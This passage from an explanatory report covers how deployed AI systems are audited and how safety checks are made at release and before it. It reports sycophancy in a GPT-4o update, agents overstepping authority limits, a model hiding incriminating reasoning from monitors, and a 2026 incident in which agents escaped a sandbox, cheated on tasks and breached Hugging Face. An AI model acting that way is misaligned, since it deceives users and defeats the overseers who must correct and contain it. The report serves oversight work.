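If the hardware is sound, this method proves that the answer came from the model that received the score. It also keeps the test questions secret from the developer, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

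The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of ordinary processors without the secure environment, relative to the GPU. Adding the secure environment roughly doubled that cost.

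Most of the penalty thus came from not using a GPU, and newer GPUs have secure environments of their own. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a model of similar size on one Nvidia H100 with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by less than 3% with 64 requests at a time and by 15% with a single request. The slowdown therefore looks manageable for a model that fits on one chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which Schnabl and colleagues said the technology did not yet support.

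Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to test a heavily quantised model. It scored 51.4% on a broad test of knowledge, against 58.9% for the more precise version on the GPU, though the GPU run also allowed longer inputs. Their design can prove that a quantised model was made from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A developer that audits the quantised version and deploys the original still has to establish whether they do.

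Attestation moves trust from the AI company to the chipmaker, and researchers have found several ways to attack secure environments. Running the audit on several makers' chips gives more confidence in the score, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the weights or the questions. The signed statement also covers only what runs inside the environment, so it would not cover an abuse monitor that Larkfield runs on a separate server or a tool that its coding agent calls over the internet. The provider also has to agree to take part.

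### Comparing a service's outputs

A customer whose provider will not cooperate can still study the model's answers. Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. When Cai and colleagues added a system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because even the right model can fail the test. Across 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines, even with randomness turned off, so the comparison has to be statistical.

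Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used such methods on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models. They tested eight models at each of three resellers. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised. On six endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine models 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 24 endpoints, although such a small trial may not represent the whole market. Model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution, missed 19% of substitutions.

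A match on identity did not guarantee similar performance. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. In another case, a reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions. A customer who checked only that benchmark could easily have missed the swap.

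A provider can also substitute another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, model equality testing did no better than chance. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a method for this problem. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and uses it to score each answer from the service:

z = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

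Here *s* is a token's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability under the genuine model), *H* is the expected surprisal at that point, and σ² is its variance. The sums run over all tokens in the answer. An answer from the genuine model should score near zero.

An honest provider may use a different temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), which shifts all the scores together. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than legitimate variations in settings would normally produce.

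An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 trial settings. The method performed worst when the other model was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, the chance of detection was at most 7%, even when the old release supplied a quarter of them.

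The method also needs the genuine weights, so an outsider can use it only for open models. Mei and colleagues want honest providers to pass despite differences in settings and default prompts, but some of those differences are configuration drift that a safety auditor needs to know about. The method still flagged one provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. From the flag alone, a customer could not tell whether the model or the prompt was different.

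Detecting any change to a model is easier than identifying the model. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. A model gives each possible token a score, and at temperature *T*, a gap of *d* between two scores makes the higher-scoring token e^(*d*/*T*) times as likely as the other. With no gap, each token appears half the time. If *T* is 0.01, a change to the model that opens a gap of 0.05 makes one token about 148 times as likely as the other, which almost disappears from the answers.

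Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. An auditor could record the pattern on the day of a safety test and know fairly soon when the service no longer matched it. But the method cannot show what changed or whether the change matters. If the wrong model was running on the first day, the auditor would learn only that the same wrong model was still there. The 2025 method, which reads the probabilities directly, costs even less, about $0.14 a year. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provide those probabilities.

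All these statistical methods are weaker against a provider that tries to cheat. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test questions, sends them to the genuine model and sends all other questions to a cheaper one. Fixed questions like LLMmap's are easy to recognise. Mei and colleagues use ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which should be harder to recognise. Secure hardware is much stronger against this trick because each answer comes with its own proof.

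### When everything matches

Even if an auditor can prove that every component and setting in Larkfield's running system is the one the testers examined, the tests may have missed something. An attacker may find a new way to phrase a request, or the assistant's browser may open a web page written after the tests to mislead it. Larkfield may also start selling the same assistant to hospitals after testing it only on office work.

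The system may also contain an ordinary mistake. In the CrowdStrike failure, a hash check would presumably have passed on every machine that crashed, because each had received the file the company sent.

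## Checking each release and deciding which changes need it

A release check examines a company's decision to send out a change, such as CrowdStrike's update. Before the company releases a new version, adds a tool or opens the service to a new group of users, someone presents evidence that the risk is acceptable, and someone else approves the change, restricts it or turns it down. The company also needs a rule for when to run the check, because a large AI service changes too often for a full review every time.

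### From proposal to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such check in some detail. It deals with three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A release goes through five steps:

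1. Staff work out whether the framework covers the change. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, decides.
2. Staff run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, concludes that it has not, or asks for deeper study.
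3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how severe harm could come about in the proposed deployment, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stricter conditions.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

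The Safety Advisory Group can therefore object to a release but cannot stop one. The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so a bad finding is more likely to lead to a restricted launch than a cancelled one.

OpenAI keeps a record of the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major deployments, the company also publishes the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions it thinks necessary. The list of things to publish does not include the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn if the leadership overruled it.

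Weak points of this kind are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, and a company's actual behaviour may be better or worse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework's sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance those safeguards have to provide.

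This gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 18 August, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

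OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened these safeguards, which suggests that the process had some effect on its decisions. But it was revising its rules while deciding whether Astra satisfied them, and outsiders had no earlier standard against which to compare the result.

### One model with several sets of permissions

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September with different permissions for different people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes at least five groups:

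| Who is using Astra | What is different |
|---|---|
| Most users | The model and its filters block much advanced cybersecurity work |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | The model also refuses most cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence, and the monitors look at more context |
| Users known or predicted to be under 18 | Limits are stricter on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance |
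| Verified security workers in a programme called Daybreak Blue | The model refuses less authorised defensive work, and individual members must turn on extra account security |
| Vetted life-science organisations | The model gives some higher-risk help with biology, and monitoring stays on |

These permissions can matter more than the choice of model. In one OpenAI test, models must write a proof-of-concept exploit, code that demonstrates how an attacker could use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5% and 90%. Daybreak Blue access raised the completion rate by 85 to 90 percentage points, whereas replacing the model changed it by less than three.

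The comparison shows what each system allows, not what its model can do. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke into 10 targets and Sol broke into one. That makes the permissions more important, and they need separate evidence. A reviewer has to ask how OpenAI verifies a security worker's identity and what happens if someone steals that worker's account, a risk OpenAI includes in its threat model.

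The safeguards also depend on how a request reaches the model. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause a conversation. It doesn't apply this monitoring to one of its programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In another, some requests carry no label linking them to earlier ones, so the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. Evidence that the monitor works in ChatGPT would not show that it can stop an agent using the second interface.

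A release check can also lead to repairs before launch. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. However, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI had to judge how much weight to give this against tests in which Astra broke security restrictions less often. Publishing both findings at least lets others disagree with that judgement.

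OpenAI has updated the card since the launch. On 22 September it corrected some health scores produced with the wrong configuration, and added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it added another appendix on "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and works across email, text messages and other services.

Dots use no new model, but OpenAI still reviewed them as a separate launch. In one test, an agent worked through a chain of tasks in which the limits on its authority often changed without anyone telling it. It overstepped those limits, with moderate consequences, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Tests of Astra on single tasks would not have shown this.

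For dangerous capabilities, however, the appendix relies on Astra's existing classification. This makes little difference for cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the highest level. It could matter more for biology, where Astra is at High, because better software around a model can sometimes make it more capable.

### Which changes need a new check

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, makes five changes in a year. The table shows which would prompt a review under each of three possible rules.

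| Change | Every named release | Jump in capability | New tools or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield launches a cheaper model that scores below the flagship on every test | Review | No review | No review |
| The flagship gets more training on customers' ratings and keeps its name | No review | No review | No review |
| The public assistant opens to 14-year-olds | No review | No review | Review |
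| New software around the coding agent doubles its success at hacking tasks | No review | Review, if someone reruns the tests | No review |
| The bank's variant gets a tool that looks up branch opening hours | No review | No review | Review |

A rule based on named releases is easy to apply, since nobody can dispute that a company has launched something called Larkfield 5. But it also lets the company control when reviews happen, because it can avoid one by calling a new model an update. A company may do this without intending to avoid review. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year without changing the name.

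Capability is a more direct indicator of danger, but someone has to measure it to know whether a review is due. The rule must also specify which earlier version to compare each model with. Suppose Larkfield must have a review whenever a model scores at least 10% higher than the previous version, and it releases eight versions that each score 9% higher than the last. The final version scores almost twice as high as the original (1.09^8 ≈ 1.99), but none of the eight triggers a review. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full review would prevent this.

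A capability rule can save work if used carefully. OpenAI did not run its Critical-level biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. This makes sense if a model that does worse on the easier tests would also do worse on the harder ones, which seems likely but not certain.

Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is becoming a poorer substitute for it. One reason, which OpenAI gives in the framework, is that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A developer could also spread its training over several updates, each just below the limit.

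A rule about tools and users catches dangers that don't depend on the model's scores. Its main fault is that it treats a tool for looking up opening hours the same as one for sending money. It can also miss important changes once a general tool is in place. After reviewers approve a web browser for Larkfield's agent, for example, the agent can use any website that opens the following week, even though the company has added no tool. The rule also leaves unclear whether ten million more users of the same kind count as new users, though they give a rare failure many more chances to happen.

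OpenAI's framework combines several of these rules. It covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covers a change in how people can use an existing model if the change makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The last condition is probably the most useful, because it depends on whether the old evidence still holds. It is also the easiest to get round, since a product team eager to launch may sincerely believe that the old report still applies.

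### Testing at intervals

A company can avoid arguments about what counts as a change by testing on fixed dates, but a harmful change made between tests then goes unexamined until the next one. If harmful changes are equally likely at any time, the wait averages half the interval, or three months when tests are six months apart. A developer that knows the dates can also schedule a risky change for the day after a test.

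Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level as a safety margin, and Gemini 3 Pro met that threshold on its cyber tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that if a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any models it develops later, up to the next regular test, will also stay below the critical level.

To illustrate the margin with invented numbers, suppose the critical level is a score of 80, models gain at most 5 points a month, and tests take place every four months. The alert threshold should then be 80 − (4 × 5) = 60. A model that scores 58 today could have successors scoring 78 by the next test, still below the critical level. But if progress speeds up to 10 points a month, the successors will pass 80 after about two months, nearly two months before the next test.

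The method therefore depends on a forecast of progress, which can be sudden. The rise from one target to 10 on OpenAI's hacking challenges came between one model and its successor. A developer that sets its own thresholds also has some reason to forecast slow progress, since this allows a higher alert threshold and fewer alerts. The external reviewers proposed naming in advance the events after which a result would no longer be valid, which would give some protection if progress was faster than forecast.

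### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, can review changes before the manufacturer makes them. Manufacturers ordinarily need a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that the manufacturer repeatedly retrains to improve it. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the product. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new review each time.

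The FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, which the agency finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of the changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess them.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

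Imagine a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it twice a year on scans from more hospitals. The manufacturer can release a new version under the plan only if it finds at least 94% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of the training data, and at least 90% at each hospital. To make the program flag tumours as well, the manufacturer needs a new review, because the plan covers only strokes.

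This works best for a product with one job and an agreed measure of success. A general chat assistant has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know which of them a change will affect. Vague wording could also make the plan almost meaningless, since approval for "improvements to helpfulness" would let Larkfield release nearly any change.

A fixed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and Larkfield tries 20 such versions independently on the same kind of test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A good plan would therefore limit attempts or require fresh test data, and would require the company to report its failures as well as the version that passed.

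OpenAI's framework also avoids some repeat checks. A deployment can rely on an existing Safeguards Report, and if a model is below the High threshold, smaller or adapted versions of it ordinarily need no further safety measures. But the FDA judges a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas OpenAI writes its own reports and decides what they cover.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

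OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

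The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI reviewed the update before launch. The results of its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and the update evidently passed them. OpenAI then compared the new version with the old one in an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

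The warnings came from experts who spent time talking to the model, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the experts' vague warning and good metrics, and it relied on the metrics.

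The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model would probably do well whether or not it was good for them. The test also used thumbs-up ratings, one of the signals that had helped to make the model sycophantic in training. A favourable result was therefore almost no help in telling a better model from a more sycophantic one. If Larkfield had an approved plan that allowed retraining whenever users preferred the new version, it could have released the same update under it.

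OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of finishing the rollout. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monthly or six-monthly tests would probably have missed the whole episode. A rule requiring a full review of every change would have delayed Sunday's edit, so strict rules need an exception for urgent repairs, with a review afterwards.

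The company then changed its process in several ways. It undertook to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a human judgement and the A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch;
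- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes address what went wrong more directly than a new trigger would have, because the update had already triggered a review. In that review, OpenAI measured the wrong things and discounted the people who had noticed something. OpenAI also concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". If that is right, a company cannot safely reserve careful reviews for large launches.

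### How much work the reviews would take

OpenAI made at least six named launches between February and September 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6 Luna. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Six reviews of that size would take about 24 person-months, or three people working full-time for the eight months.

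This figure is only a rough guide, partly because it depends on what counts as a release. The GPT-5.6 family contains Sol, Terra and Luna, so counting each model separately gives nine releases and 36 person-months. Including Dots would add another four person-months. These totals exclude unnamed updates like the one to GPT-4o.

The amount of work each review would take is just as uncertain. The DeepMind reviewers examined one argument about one kind of harm, and they worked mostly from public documents. A decision on Astra would need separate arguments about cyberattacks by users, unauthorised actions by the model and help with biological weapons, among others. But some of the reviewers were new to safety cases, and later reviews could reuse earlier work. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. If the first review took four person-months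 and each of the next five took one, the total would be nine person-months.

Time may be a bigger problem than staff. The DeepMind review lasted three months. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability, released Sol and Luna 19 days after that, and launched dots a week later. Four or five people working full time could in principle do four person-months of work in 27 days, if they had the right skills and OpenAI gave them the documents on the first day.

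Developers have mostly looked to automation to keep up. When OpenAI published its framework in 2025, there were reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests do make it easier to check every version. But GPT-4o's results on them looked good, and only people who had talked to the model sensed a problem before launch.

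## Checks before release: training, testing and internal use

By the time a model gets a release check, the company has trained it, tested it and perhaps let its own staff use it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argued that a model can cause serious harm before then. It warned that an agent used inside a company could sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen even during training, and testing the model just before its public release would not catch any of these harms.

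METR pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone puts their work to use, and argued that developers of the most powerful AI should have to do the same. It also objected to secrecy, because if a company announces a model only on release, the public has already borne a risk it didn't know about or agree to.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules that year required safeguards during development only for systems with Critical capability.

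### Five transitions before a release

A model usually goes through at least five transitions before the public can use it:

| Transition | What changes | What an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| A training run starts | The model's abilities and habits begin to shift in ways nobody can fully predict | The training tasks, what earns a reward, who watches the run and what would stop it |
| The model first gets tools | It can run commands and alter files as well as write text | Permissions, shared passwords, and whether separate agents can reach each other |
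| Testing begins with a network connection | A mistake can affect computers that belong to other people | Whether the isolation survives a determined attack, and who can shut the test down |
| Staff start using the model for real work | It handles the company's own code and data, and people come to rely on it | Tests of its behaviour, the reach of the monitoring, and whether staff can undo its actions |
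| The model helps to build the next one | Its faults can pass into another model's code, training data or grading | What it contributed to the new model, and who reviewed that work independently |

The order varies. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, the model may have tools from the start. A developer can also connect a model to a network by accident, for example by running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, and overlooking another service that links the sandbox to the internet.

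The safeguards a company can rely on change as a model moves from research to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company cannot yet count on the model to behave as intended, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. During internal deployment, employees have to give the model wider access to use it for practical work, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

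Internal use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving some of its staff a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session, then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all of low severity, and then restored limited access. The replay is only weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed them after seeing these cases. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before more of its staff could use it.

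The last transition in the table is the hardest for outsiders to observe. An unreleased model can still affect a released one, for example by generating its training data. OpenAI has said it will also run alignment tests on unreleased models, including those whose outputs it uses to train other models (distillation).

### The Hugging Face incident

METR's scenarios were hypothetical when it described them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in happened during an internal test of how well the models could hack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

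Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

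About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release check would have covered it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, but in a different system from the one the public used. To measure the model's full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

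After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt from its coding product cut this rate to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter prompts used in research. Someone who checked only the product could therefore have given it a good result and learned little about the risk in OpenAI's laboratory.

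### Warnings from training

The behaviour first appeared in training. On 8 May an agent could not finish a spreadsheet task because the files it needed were online and it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get out through a shared service that supplied software packages. Within days, agents were using the same service to leave each other messages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around the same time. This was more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

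On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the company's report as describing several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

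OpenAI was relying on at least four safeguards that did not hold:

| Safeguard | How it failed | Check that could have found the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox blocked direct access to the internet | Agents got out through the package service | An attack on the sandbox by a model at least as capable, before the test |
| Agents on separate tasks could not communicate | They left messages in the package service | A review of transcripts from the training runs in May |
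| Staff would stop a dangerous run | On 27 June they let the evaluation continue | A drill, and a look at who had the authority to stop a run |
| The rebuilt package service was secure | Agents reached the internet through it on 8 July | A fresh attack on the rebuilt service before testing resumed |

A review of the test would also have helped. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. However, removing every unsolved task could have hidden a new ability, because a stronger model might have solved one.

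The best opportunity for a check was probably during training. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning that the models had written at that stage and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common over time. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got hold of it, copied it and received the reward. A reviewer who compared transcripts from early and late in the run might have noticed the trend, though OpenAI knew what to look for when it did its review.

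Testing each model separately would also have missed how one model's actions made another more dangerous without changing its weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control.

OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluations. When it replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, it found that the system would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of that incident. A real case in September is better evidence. The sandbox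 failed again when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

METR's figures for the size of the July incident are probably sound. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their account of the agents' aims is less certain. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read much of the material. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for the answers.

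Other companies may have similar problems. METR notes that people have reported improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents too.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a check that would come much earlier than release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

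The guidelines deal with technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what a developer would have to address:

- **Alignment.** The developer checks the training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, and penalises a model for exploiting its environment. It tracks how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and sets a level at which training must stop. Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide what monitors need to see.
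- **Containment.** The developer repeatedly attacks the sandbox, and every service that the model could touch, using versions of the model saved during training.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, calls a person and automatically pauses the run before it does harm. The developer stores transcripts where nobody can alter them.

These measures closely match the July failures. For instance, the containment rule would require the developer to attack systems like the package service.

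As with releases, the people deciding whether to continue would work for OpenAI, which wants to continue. The company's November account of the three stages says that the Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A safety case for training has to support the claim that the developer can safely keep changing a system it does not yet fully understand. This differs from the claim in a release case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context. During training, the risk falls on the developer and anyone whose computers the model might reach, rather than on customers. Test scores matter less than they do at release, because the next few weeks of training may change them, and the strength of the sandbox matters more. *Safety cases for frontier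 AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but not internal or external deployment. Read strictly, they would have applied to the training runs in May, when the behaviour first appeared, but not to the evaluation in which it led to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could close this gap by requiring a similar case before any evaluation that gives a capable model tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully carried it out.

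### Objections to checking early

One objection to early checks is that a version saved halfway through training may behave quite differently from the finished model. A company could also spend months arguing about a model that it later abandons.

An early check can assess whether the sandbox would hold against a somewhat stronger model than the present one, and whether anyone would notice if it didn't, but its result shouldn't be treated as a verdict on the final model. Biological laboratories similarly take precautions before they know exactly what an experiment will produce. The developer still has to guess how much stronger the model might become before the next check. Google DeepMind faces the same difficulty when it sets alert thresholds.

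Later checks are also necessary. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Examining the plans for the training run could not have revealed this.

Another objection is that early checks slow research, as they did at OpenAI. In August the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

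False alarms could also cause many pauses. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If a run produced ten false alerts of this kind a day and staff failed to resolve 5% of them in time, the run would pause about once every two days. Too many pauses would give staff a strong incentive to dismiss alerts, as they did in June.

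A company can limit delays by applying the strictest checks only where a model could do serious damage. OpenAI reserves its tightest controls for Astra and other work related to hacking, and it let suspended work resume case by case. Companies also have to weigh the delays against the harm and disruption an incident would cause. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and everything derived from it, and had to rebuild much of its research infrastructure.

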